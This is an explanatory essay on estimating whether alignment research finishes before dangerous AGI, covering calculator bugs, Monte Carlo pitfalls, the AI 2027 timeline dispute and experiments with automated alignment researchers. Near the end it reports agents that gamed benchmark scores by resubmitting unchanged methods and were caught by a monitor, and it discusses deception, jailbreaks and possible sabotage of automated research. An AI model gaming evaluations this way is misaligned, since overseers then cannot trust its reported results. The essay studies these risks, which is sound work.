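The fraction s is the organisation's share of all alignment progress times how much the person speeds up the organisation. In a discussion of the tool, frib defended defaults of 5% for the share and 1% for the speed-up. For the share, frib assumed that there were about ten medium-sized organisations and that many more would follow. For the speed-up, frib assumed a core research team of about ten people, in which the person is only slightly better than the candidate who would otherwise have got the job. One commenter thought the defaults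 should be lower, and frib had talked to people who thought they should be higher.

Together the defaults give an s of 0.05%, which over a 40-year career makes the solution arrive about a week earlier. The person prevents extinction only if dangerous AGI would have arrived between the new solution date and the old one. With frib's own inputs, the calculator gave a 13% probability of doom and a 3 in 100,000 chance that a researcher who spends a whole career at a medium-sized organisation would prevent it. However, frib claimed no special knowledge about the inputs and was unsure whether the code correctly converted the continuous model into discrete steps.

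In a growing field, speeding up the clock raises P more than adding researchers in the same proportion, because a faster clock also brings forward all future recruitment. In the baseline example, doubling the clock speed raises P from 36% to 58%, the figure for the constant field, while doubling the growing field's workforce raises it only to 45%. Similarly, a permanent 0.05% increase in clock speed raises P by about 1 in 7,000, while the same increase in the baseline workforce raises it by about 1 in 17,000. A user who expects the field to grow and treats s as extra labour will therefore overestimate their impact by a factor of more than two.

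The model can also give AGI its own faster clock, to include the possibility that a person's work speeds up AGI. If both clocks speed up by the same fraction over the same period, the two dates move but their order stays the same, so the person has no effect on P.

### An error in the probability of doom

One user of the calculator noticed that raising the chance that safety research could work also raised the probability of doom. When they set that chance to 0%, the risk came out as zero. The author, frib, found that the calculation had left out the cases in which safety is impossible.

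The full model contains two routes to doom. In one, alignment is solvable but dangerous AGI arrives first. In the other, dangerous AGI arrives and alignment has no solution, which has the probability

(total probability of dangerous AGI) × (1 − probability that alignment is solvable)

The calculator had omitted this second term. The next table shows how much it matters in the baseline example, assuming AGI is certain to arrive and always fatal if alignment is unsolved.

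| Chance that alignment is solvable | Probability of doom | With the second term missing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | 64% |
| 80% | 71% | 51% |
| 50% | 82% | 32% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% |

After correcting the code, frib said that the error had not affected the tool's final result, the person's chance of preventing doom. This is correct because, in the model, one person's work cannot make an unsolvable problem solvable. The missing term is therefore the same with and without that work, and it cancels when the calculator subtracts one probability of doom from the other.

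The formula in frib's explanation also has the inequality in its first term reversed, so it counts the cases in which the solution comes before dangerous AGI. Anyone rebuilding the calculator from the text needs to flip the inequality. An extreme input also reveals this mistake. If every solution date is later than every AGI date, the first term should equal the whole probability of dangerous AGI, but the printed version gives zero.

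## Monte Carlo versions and where they go wrong

Apart Research used Monte Carlo simulation to arrive at 58.73%, drawing random pairs of dates and counting how often the solution came first. Forecasters often use this method for the completion probability, P, because it can handle many uncertain inputs at once. It also makes mistakes easy to miss, because badly chosen inputs produce a percentage that looks as precise as any other.

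### The algorithm

For the baseline example, one run of the simulation has four steps.

1. Draw an arrival date, T, of 2, 5, 10 or 20 years, with probabilities of 20, 30, 30 and 20%.
2. Compute the cumulative effort at that date, E(T) = 2,000 + 5,000 (e^(0.2T) − 1).
3. Draw a random number U between 0 and 1, and set the required effort, D, to 2,000 × 1,000^U.
4. Count the run as a success if D is at most E(T).

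The estimate of P is the share of many runs that succeed. For example, if U is 0.3 in one run, D is about 15,900 researcher-years. That run succeeds if T is ten years, because the field has done 33,900 researcher-years of work by then, and fails if T is five years, because it has done only 10,590.

The estimate varies from one simulation to the next, with a standard error of √(P(1 − P)/n) for n runs. With a P of 36% and 10,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, so 95% of simulations would give an answer between 35 and 37%. A forecaster who has a formula for F can skip steps 3 and 4 and average F(E(T)) over the runs instead, which cuts the standard error to 0.2 points.

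Sampling error matters more when measuring a small effect. Speeding up alignment research by 0.05%, the default for one person's career in frib's calculator, raises the baseline P by about 1 in 7,000. If the simulations with and without that person use independent random draws, each needs more than 20 million runs to bring the standard error of the difference down to the size of the effect. If they use the same draws, 7,000 runs are enough, because most of the noise cancels.

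A few seconds of computing make the sampling error in P negligible. More runs don't reduce errors in the distributions the simulation draws from, and those errors can change P by tens of percentage points.

### Drawing D and T independently

Drawing D separately from T assumes that the two are independent. To see how much this matters, a forecaster can keep both distributions unchanged and vary only which values occur together. The table shows two extreme cases, one in which the earliest arrivals always come with the lowest values of D and one in which they always come with the highest.

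| Relationship | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12% | 24% | 41% | 71% | 36% |
| Early arrival with low D | 58% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Early arrival with high D | 0% | 0% | 70% | 100% | 41% |

P falls when early arrival comes with an easy problem because the overall distribution of D is fixed, so matching the easy problems to early dates leaves only hard ones for the late dates. In the second row, arrival in 20 years always comes with a D above 500,000 researcher-years, and the field has done only 270,000 by then.

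This differs from the earlier calculation, where lowering the upper limit for D at early dates raised P to 41%. That change made alignment easier at early dates and no harder at late ones, so it also made alignment easier overall. The earlier calculation is right if the forecaster's distribution of D describes only late arrivals. If the distribution covers all arrival dates together, easier problems at some dates imply harder ones at others, and the present calculation is right.

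Most real relationships are looser than the ones in the table. Someone who gives a 50% chance each to the strict low-D relationship and to independence should average the two results, which gives 26%.

### Limits that hold for any relationship

Strict orderings don't produce the lowest and highest possible values of P. To find those, pick any amount of effort x. If D is at most x and the effort at arrival is at least x, the researchers finish in time. The chance that two events both happen is at least the sum of their probabilities minus one, so

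P ≥ F(x) + Pr(E(T) ≥ x) − 1

The researchers can finish only if D is at most x or the effort at arrival is above x. The chance that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

P ≤ F(x) + Pr(E(T) > x)

Both statements hold for every x, so the forecaster can use whichever x gives the tightest limit. In the baseline example, the forecaster only needs to check the four possible levels of effort.

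| x (researcher-years) | F(x) | P is at least | P is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,460 | 12% | 12 + 100 − 100 = 12% | 12 + 80 = 92% |
| 10,590 | 24% | 24 + 80 − 100 = 4% | 24 + 50 = 74% |
| 33,900 | 41% | 41 + 50 − 100 = −9% | 41 + 20 = 61% |
| 270,000 | 71% | 71 + 20 − 100 = −9% | 71 + 0 = 71% |

P must therefore lie between 12 and 61%, whatever the relationship between D and T.

These limits are known as the Makarov bounds. According to *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (Zhang and Richardson, 2024), Andrey Kolmogorov posed the problem for sums, and Makarov and Rüschendorf solved it independently in 1982. Medical statisticians use a version for differences because they can measure how some patients do with a treatment and how others do without it, but never both outcomes for the same patient. Alignment forecasters have a similar problem because D and T will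 each take only one value, so no data can show how they vary together. The formula in *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) has an erroneous minus sign in front of the lower limit, which would prevent the limit from ever being above zero.

Zhang and Richardson prove that some relationship between the two quantities reaches each limit exactly if at least one of them is discrete, as T is here. The lower limit of 12% is the chance that D is below 4,460, in which case researchers finish by the earliest date whatever the relationship. The upper limit of 61% requires the difficulty of the problem to match the time available nearly every time. When researchers have 20 years, D is between 34,000 and 135,000, too much for ten years but not for 20. When they have ten, D is between about 4,300 and 34,000. When they have two, the problem is one of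 the remaining easy ones. No forecaster would believe in such a close match, so the range of 16 to 41% from the strict orderings is a better guide to how much a realistic relationship could matter.

### Where a relationship might come from

Several mechanisms would make early arrival correlate with low D. Forethought suggests that very early systems may be unusually easy to align. Intelligence may also turn out to be simple, in which case building it and aligning it would both take less work than people expect. Governments that delay AI because alignment looks hard would create the same correlation by making AI arrive later when D is high.

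Such a delay still raises P. But if the timeline already includes the delay, most of the extra years go to hard problems. An independent simulation spreads those years evenly, so some go to easy problems that didn't need them, and P comes out too high.

Forethought also says that automated AI research may leave less time for safety work on short timelines, which suggests the opposite relationship. If the rush makes alignment take more work, early arrival goes with high D. A simulation that draws arrival and D independently then gives a P that is too low, though only by about five points even if the relationship is strict.

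Effort can also depend on the arrival date. Rapid AI progress might both bring arrival forward and attract more people to alignment. If effort grows at 30% a year when arrival is in two or five years and at 10% when it is later, P is 31%. If the two growth rates are instead equally likely whatever the date, P is 37%. The dependence lowers P because fast growth has little time to help when arrival is early, and growth is slow when arrival is late. Alignment work by AI systems also links effort to the arrival date, because systems capable of it would probably appear shortly before transformative AI.

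### Allowing D below the effort already spent

The earlier comparison of distributions cut off the lognormal below 2,000 researcher-years because that much effort has already been spent. In a simulation that skips this step, about 5% of the draws fall below 2,000, and all of them count as successes.

This raises P from 31% to 35%. The error is largest for early arrival, where it nearly doubles the chance of finishing within two years, from 6% to 11%. Apart's curve of solution dates has the same flaw.

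The error can also reverse the apparent effect of greater uncertainty. One standard deviation of this lognormal is a factor of 8.6. If a forecaster widens that to a factor of 30 and keeps the median at 63,000, P rises from 35% to 39% in the faulty simulation, but falls from 31% to 28% in the correct one. The wider distribution has more of its probability below 2,000, which the faulty simulation counts as success and the correct one deletes.

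The fix is to discard any draw of D below 2,000 and draw again. Some programmers instead raise such draws to exactly 2,000. This puts them in the permitted range but doesn't change the result, because a D of 2,000 still counts as a success at every date.

### Drawing a quantity too often

Forecasters are usually unsure how fast the field will grow. Suppose someone's best guess is the baseline's 20% a year, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If their spreadsheet has one row per year and draws a new random growth rate for each row, high and low years tend to cancel, so almost every run ends up with average growth close to 20%.

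If the uncertainty is about the long-run rate, the simulation should draw one rate per run and use it in every year. The logarithm of yearly effort after 20 years then has a standard deviation of 20 × 0.1 = 2.0. With a new draw each year, the standard deviation is only √20 × 0.1 = 0.45.

| | One draw per run | A new draw each year |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers after 20 years, one standard deviation below the centre | 7,400 | 35,000 |
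| Researchers after 20 years, centre | 55,000 | 55,000 |
| Researchers after 20 years, one standard deviation above the centre | 403,000 | 85,000 |

In the baseline example, this mistake barely affects P, which is about 36% either way. D covers such a wide range that the gains from fast growth and the losses from slow growth almost cancel. But the mistake hides how much P depends on growth. Yearly draws almost never produce a long-run growth rate of 10% or 30%, which would move P to 28% or 45%, respectively.

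P itself can be badly wrong when D has a narrower distribution. If D were certain to be 500,000 researcher-years, the field would need unusually fast growth to finish even by year 20. P would be about 7% with one draw per run and about 1% with yearly draws.

Yearly draws are right for fluctuations that don't last, such as a single bad year for funding. A forecaster who is also unsure of the long-run rate can draw that rate once per run and add a smaller random change each year. The 403,000 in the table suggests that a standard deviation of ten points is too large for a rate that lasts 20 years, or that growth would slow long before then.

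Redrawing D within a run causes a much larger error. Some simulations move forward one year at a time and check at the end of each year whether the field has finished. If the code draws a new D at each check, every year brings another chance that the problem turns out to be easy. In the baseline example, this raises P from 36% to 69% and makes success by year 20 almost certain. D is an unknown but fixed fact about alignment, so each run should draw it only once.

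### Averages that never settle

Besides P, a simulation can estimate how much work remains when transformative AI arrives, by averaging the shortfall, D − E(T), over all runs and counting successes as zero. In the baseline example, the average is about 255,000 researcher-years.

If D instead has a Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 0.2, P is almost the same, at 37%, but the average shortfall is infinite. A simulation still gives a finite average because it draws only finitely many values, and that average depends mostly on the largest draw. It is typically around 10^16 researcher-years with 1,000 runs and around 10^20 with 10,000 runs, which is more than everyone now alive could do in ten billion years. Adding runs normally makes an average more accurate, but here each tenfold increase in runs makes the average about 10,000 times as large.

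The same problem affects every Pareto distribution with a shape of 1 or less. For shapes between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so the sample average converges very slowly and the usual standard error is meaningless.

P doesn't have this problem, because each run contributes only zero or one, however large D is. A forecaster who also wants to know how close the field comes can report another probability, such as the chance that it has done at least a tenth of the required work by the arrival date. That chance is 69% in the baseline example and 60% with the Pareto distribution.

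### Geometric means

Some simulations produce a probability in each run instead of a success or a failure. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard, with a 1% chance of finishing in time, or easy, with a 60% chance. In 1,000 cases, researchers would finish in about 5 of the 500 hard ones and 300 of the 500 easy ones. The total is 305, so P is 30.5%, the ordinary average of 1% and 60%.

The geometric mean, which is the square root of 1% × 60%, is only 7.7%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead, here 1 to 99 and 3 to 2, and converting back to a probability gives 11%, which is also far too low.

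An essay submitted to a 2022 contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by FTX, used the geometric mean of odds in this way to estimate the chance that AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. It started from a model by Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires six things to all happen. Forty-two survey respondents gave a probability for each step. Each of 5,000 artificial forecasts then multiplied six of their answers, one per step, each taken from a randomly chosen respondent. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had recombined estimates in the same way for the Fermi paradox.

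The geometric mean of the odds in these 5,000 forecasts gave the essay's headline result, a 1.6% risk of catastrophe. The ordinary average was 9.65%. The author emphasised that more than half of the forecasts were below 3%, and concluded that people probably live in a low-risk world.

Several readers objected to the headline figure of 1.6%. They argued that if the forecasts describe possible worlds and how likely each one is, the overall risk has to be the ordinary average. One reader noted that the essay gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35% = 2.7% to the overall risk, which is more than the essay's figure for all worlds combined.

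The author replied that both averages only summarized the distribution, that the preference for the geometric mean was weak, and that the distribution itself mattered more. Suppose the average house in a neighbourhood has a 10% chance of catching fire each year, but houses wired by one careless electrician have a 50% chance and the rest have 1%. An owner who knows this would find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to sell or do nothing. This is a good argument for showing the spread of results, but it doesn't support the 1.6%, because an owner who can't find out still faces the ordinary average of 10%.

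A geometric mean of odds can be a reasonable way to combine several people's answers to the same question, which may explain the confusion. One of the critics suggested using it to combine opinions about each input, then running the simulation and taking the ordinary average of the results.

The essay's simulation also treated the steps as independent, which the author called the biggest limitation. It mixed answers from different people, which removes any tendency for one person to be optimistic or pessimistic about every step. Suppose one respondent gives 10% for each of the six steps and another gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives forecasts of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If each step's answer comes from either person at random, the average falls to 2.6%. In the survey, people's own forecasts averaged about 17%, compared with just under 10% after mixing.

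In the baseline example, the geometric mean of the chances of success at the four dates, weighted by the probability of each date, is 30%, while the correct figure is 36%. The same method gives a 60% chance of failure, so the two results add up to only 90%. The geometric mean is also zero whenever one date has no chance of success. This happens in the earlier case with 8,000 researcher-years of routine testing, where P is 26%.

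### Varying the inputs of a fixed structure

A simulation can vary every input and still cover only a small part of what might happen. Suppose a forecaster gives D a uniform distribution from 2,000 to 2,000,000 researcher-years, which makes P about 3%. To test this result, they let the upper limit vary from 1,000,000 to 3,000,000. P then ranges from 2 to 7%, which suggests that the answer is reliable. But a log-uniform distribution over the original range gives 36%, and the test could not show this because it changed only the upper limit and kept the distribution uniform.

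A similar problem arose with a simulation of AI timelines, the kind of model forecasters use to get a distribution for T. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, came with a simulation of when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One version extended a trend in the time horizons of AI systems, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests them. A system's time horizon is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, at which the system completes a given share of them, here 80%.

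The simulation started from a time horizon of 15 minutes and estimated when the horizon would reach a threshold that the forecasters regarded as superhuman coding. It drew several inputs at random, including the threshold and the horizon's doubling time. In roughly 40% of the runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, showed what this rule implies. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, the one after that 3.6, and so on. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

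4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

so the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years. The starting horizon and the threshold don't appear in this formula. However far apart they are, the curve gets from one to the other within 45 months.

A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035. The next table shows why, using a threshold of 256 hours, or about a month and a half of full-time work. The table leaves out the simulation's allowance for AI speeding up AI research.

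| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Each doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 | 3.8 years | 2.4 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 46 | 17 years | 3.7 years |

Starting 60 billion times lower adds more than 13 years if the doubling time is constant, but about 15 months if doubling times shrink. The forecasters also used exactly 15 minutes and 10% in every run, so the spread of their results left out any uncertainty about the 10%, which titotal considered one of the most influential numbers in the model. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, let the 10% vary in a later version.

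titotal also fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's data. Both matched the data closely, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030 while the other reached only a few months. Six possible curves, each with a story about which data to trust, put superhuman coding anywhere from less than a year away to never.

The forecasters replied most fully in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They agreed that many different curves fit the data, and they paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. One was a bug in how the model sped up AI research as AI systems improved, and fixing it moved the median date by about nine months. This fix, along with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the forecasters' own, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of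 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

But they defended the assumption that doubling times shrink, and said they should have given it more weight. An AI system better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so if such systems are possible, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. They also expect that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks.

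The argument from infinite horizons is a reason to include curves that eventually reach infinity, but it doesn't by itself show that they do so within four years. Lifland also replied, in a comment on titotal's critique, that the chance by the end of 2027 would stay above 10% for someone very confident that doubling times don't shrink in this way. So without the disputed rule, the simulation still gave some support to an early date, but much less than its headline figures suggested.

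Applying the same rule to effort would distort a calculation of P. At the baseline's growth rate, yearly effort doubles about every 3.5 years. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, effort would become infinite after about 35 years. Any run with a later arrival date would then succeed, even if D were a trillion researcher-years. A forecaster who is unsure about the structure should run the simulation with several, then report each result and an average weighted by each structure's plausibility.

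### Checking someone else's simulation

A reader can find most of these errors by changing an input and checking whether the answer moves as it should. The expected results below are for the baseline example.

- Set the arrival date to today. P should be zero, because alignment is not solved yet. A lognormal without its cut-off gives 5%.
- Fix the arrival date at 20 years and leave everything else alone. P should be 71%, which a reader can confirm on a calculator. Code that redraws D every year gives almost 100%.
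- Run the simulation again with different random numbers. With 10,000 runs, P should change by about half a point. A reported average that changes by a factor of ten or more probably has no finite mean.
- Copy the simulated values of D and T into a spreadsheet and shuffle one column. If P changes by more than sampling error, the simulation contains a relationship between them, and its author should be able to explain it. Sorting both columns from low to high gives 16%, and sorting them in opposite directions gives 41%.
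- Look at a few individual runs. If growth is uncertain but the field has between 35,000 and 85,000 researchers after 20 years in most of them, the code is probably drawing a new growth rate each year.
- Calculate the probability of failure with the same kind of average as the probability of success. The two should add up to 100%.
- Multiply every value of D by a million. P should fall to zero. If it hardly changes, the structure has fixed the answer, as it had in the runs that started from 15 nanoseconds.
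- Turn off each disputed assumption in turn. The author of *The practical value of flawed models* did this with the *AI 2027* code, setting the probability of shrinking doubling times to about zero.
- Run the model backwards and compare it with the past. titotal found that the *AI 2027* simulation implied that AI research was already 66% faster than in 2022, while one of its own forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped up part of that research by 3 to 30%. The AI Futures Project traced this mismatch to the bug in its code. A poor match is a reason to look for a mistake, but not always a reason to reject the model. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes this kind of challenge but argues that titotal's demand for a close fit to past data goes too far in several places.

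## Counting the work of AI systems as effort

Most of the effort paths so far give the same total effort by a given date whether transformative AI is a month or 15 years away. This stops making sense once AI systems do alignment research, because effort would then rise steeply in the last years before transformative AI, whenever it arrives.

A forecaster who ties this rise to a calendar date misjudges both early and late arrivals. Suppose they expect arrival in about ten years and therefore multiply the baseline's yearly effort by ten after year eight. The calculation then includes no help from AI for arrival at two or five years, although a system about to transform the world could presumably have done some research beforehand. For arrival at 20 years, it includes 12 years of help, which takes total effort past the upper limit of D and makes success certain. P comes to 48%, compared with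 58% if the calculation includes two years of help for every arrival date.

### An effort path tied to the arrival date

To fix this, the forecaster can let cumulative effort depend on the arrival date, T, as well as on the current date, t. Suppose effort runs at b times its ordinary rate for the last L years before arrival. Until this surge begins, the total is E(t), as before. During the surge it is

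E(t, T) = E(t) + (b − 1) × [E(t) − E(T − L)]

The bracket holds the ordinary effort since the surge began. The multiplier is b − 1 because E(t) already includes that effort once. Only the total at arrival affects the result, so

P = ∫ f(T) F(E(T, T)) dT

The required effort, D, is still independent of T, so F doesn't change. (The earlier limits of 12 and 61% for a D that depends on T assumed the old effort path and would need recalculating.)

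If transformative AI arrives in ten years, the baseline field would do about 12,200 researcher-years of work in the last two. A tenfold surge over those two years adds nine times that, or about 109,600, and raises the total from 33,900 to about 143,600. The chance that the total is enough rises from 41% to 62%.

| Arrival | No surge | Ten times the progress | Twice the progress |
|---|---|---|---|
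| 2 years | 12% | 37% | 18% |
| 5 years | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| 10 years | 41% | 62% | 45% |
| 20 years | 71% | 91% | 75% |
| P | 36% | 58% | 41% |

The last column assumes that ten times the labour yields only about twice the progress (10^0.3), which is Cook and Corlouer's guess for diminishing returns to spending. It applies this exponent only to the surge and counts all earlier researcher-years in full. If the same diminishing returns apply to people's ordinary work, the surge raises P from the earlier figure of 26% to only 29%.

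A tenfold surge adds between 20 and 26 percentage points to P at every arrival date. In a field that grows exponentially, the last two years contain a large share of all the work, so a surge in those years multiplies the total by at least four. The gain is largest for arrival in two years, but that row requires the surge to start today. If every arrival date except that one gets the surge, P is 53%.

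Cook and Corlouer's "fire alarm" is a similar surge, but of money. It also raised the best rate of spending before the alarm, which they thought might surprise readers.

### How long the surge lasts

AI systems may become useful for alignment research only a few months before transformative AI arrives. The next table uses a shorter surge and keeps everything else the same.

| Length of surge | Ten times the progress | Twice the progress |
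|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 36% |
| 3 months | 42% | 37% |
| 6 months | 47% | 38% |
| 1 year | 52% | 39% |
| 2 years | 58% | 41% |

The chance of completion depends on the logarithm of effort, so the first three months add as much to it as the whole second year. Because of these diminishing returns, a surge of a few months hardly matters.

More AI systems can make up for a shorter surge only if their labour counts in full. If it does, fitting the labour of the two-year surge into three months requires about 62 times the ordinary rate of labour, and P is again 58%. If returns diminish, 62 times the labour produces only about 3.4 times the progress, and P is 38%, compared with 41% when the same labour is spread over two years.

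### Experiments with automated researchers

The evidence on what this labour is worth is recent, and most of it comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. A system must first be able to repeat existing research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later.

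By 2026, Anthropic was testing agents on new alignment research. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with little human involvement. A month later, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The score measured what share of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance was closed by the training.

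Two human researchers spent seven days refining four known methods and closed 23% of the gap. After five more days and 800 agent-hours, the agents had closed 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics (94%) and, less well, on coding (47%), but their second-best method made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. That trial tested a single idea with a simple scoring method, so other work of this kind might still transfer, but the result shows that a large gain on small models may add little to E(T, T).

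The agents also did much worse without different starting points, because they all quickly settled on similar ideas. This is some evidence for an exponent below 1, since ten copies of one system may repeat much of each other's work.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a larger study, followed in August. It gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on small open models in runs of about 30 minutes, and kept those that raised scores on three to five safety benchmarks. On all ten problems, the model trained with the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents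 had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

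Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could test and revise their ideas and the human researchers couldn't. The agents' result is also inflated, because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods and some of them scored high by luck. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

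Many people expect AI labour to matter because it is much cheaper than human labour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours use 32 agent-hours, which cost about $130 at the study's rate of $4 an hour. The human ideas took up to 34 hours per problem, or about $5,100 at $150 an hour. The two look similarly productive per hour on this task, but the human work costs nearly 40 times as much.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a fuller account of the study, gives reasons for caution. The agents had to preserve the models' general abilities, but scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The check on those abilities had too few questions to reject falls of that size. A monitor also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

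The same account describes a test closer to the surge in the calculation, in which a current model helps align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Trained on that data, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is a striking result for 60 hours of work, but passing an audit for ten known failures is much easier than solving alignment.

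### From a share of the work to a speed-up

None of these experiments measures b, the factor by which effort rises across the whole field. Anthropic's figures for its own operations come closer. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* (September 2026) that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, and does none of it fully autonomously.

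Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Records may be a better basis than surveys of staff opinion. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. But Anthropic is still measuring itself, and the index covers AI research as a whole, most of which is not alignment research.

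The share of work that AI does also isn't a direct measure of the speed-up. If the 26% took no time and the rest went no faster, research would speed up by a factor of 1/0.74, or 1.35. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest. But for a tenfold speed-up, the work that remains at human speed must shrink to a tenth of the original total. Anthropic has already encountered this limit, known as Amdahl's law. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

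Counting agents gives a very different estimate of effort. About 30,000 were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research, and about 12% of the computing power for research done by AI. If 12% of the agents also work on safety, that is about 3,600 agents working around the clock. In a year they work as many hours as nearly 16,000 people working 2,000 hours each, about 16 times the baseline's invented workforce of 1,000.

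A forecaster could therefore use figures from the same announcement to justify a b of 1.35 or 17. The higher figure counts every agent-hour as an hour of a standard researcher's time, which is hard to reconcile with how much of the work people still lead. The 12% safety share may be too low, since CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that Anthropic counted computing power as capabilities work when it helped safety and capabilities equally.

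### Whether safety or capabilities research speeds up first

People who expect AI systems to supply most of the effort are thinking of the full-value surge. In the tenfold case, AI labour makes up at least three quarters of all the work done by the arrival date. These people propose starting with research that experiments or formal proofs can check, then using the results to help automate the harder conceptual work. They also point out that more capable AI systems can put more labour into checking each other.

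But AI labour can also speed up capabilities research, possibly sooner than safety research. One forecaster informally predicted which areas would first see a tenfold speed-up. The forecaster rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors, averaged these ratings with those of three AI models, and combined the averages into a score out of ten for how easily automation could speed up each area. Capabilities research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21. Building tools and workflows for AI agents scored highest, at 7.35, and alignment theory lowest, at 4.04.

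Most of the gap comes from a difference in feedback. A capabilities researcher can usually tell from a benchmark score whether an idea worked, while alignment researchers often have no such measure. Without this factor the two groups would be almost equal, at 6.0 and 5.9. The main factor in favour of safety research is that it depends less on computing power, so extra labour helps it more. The order would reverse if that factor's weight were a little more than doubled. The forecaster was very uncertain about the weights and had spent only about a week on the question.

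One critic expected the feedback problem to get worse for capabilities research. Once AI systems can do most week-long tasks, a developer needs even longer tasks to tell whether a new system is better, so each test takes longer. Many safety experiments would still take minutes or hours. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may instead improve more slowly than capabilities. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour, but harder alignment failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days.

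The completion probability, P, depends on how much AI labour speeds up alignment research relative to capabilities research. Suppose it speeds up capabilities research eightfold, so that the last two years before arrival take three months and every arrival date comes 21 months earlier. If alignment research runs at ten times its ordinary rate during those three months, P is 36%, the same as with no AI labour on either side. If it runs at twice its ordinary rate, P falls to 30%, so automating research makes alignment less likely to be finished in time.

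This calculation applies only to a timeline that leaves out AI's effect on capabilities research. If the timeline already includes that effect, the forecaster should shorten the surge but not change the dates.

### Checking the work

Automated research may also fail in ways that nobody notices. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that automating alignment research could fail even if AI systems don't deliberately sabotage it. The paper focuses mainly on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an honesty test on today's models implies about a more capable successor.

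Training on human approval makes errors on such tasks harder to find, because the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, and they can produce more research than anyone has time to check. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but a mistake in alignment research might not be noticed until a dangerous system has been deployed.

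The August study largely avoids this problem because it uses benchmarks to determine which methods work. It cites Bowkis and colleagues and acknowledges that its results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither establishes how much of D consists of work that a benchmark can score.

Any part of the work that stays at human speed limits the surge. Suppose people spend a fifth of their research time checking results and AI systems can't speed this up. Then progress can't exceed five times the ordinary rate, however many agents do the rest. A two-year surge at that limit gives a P of 50% instead of 58%.

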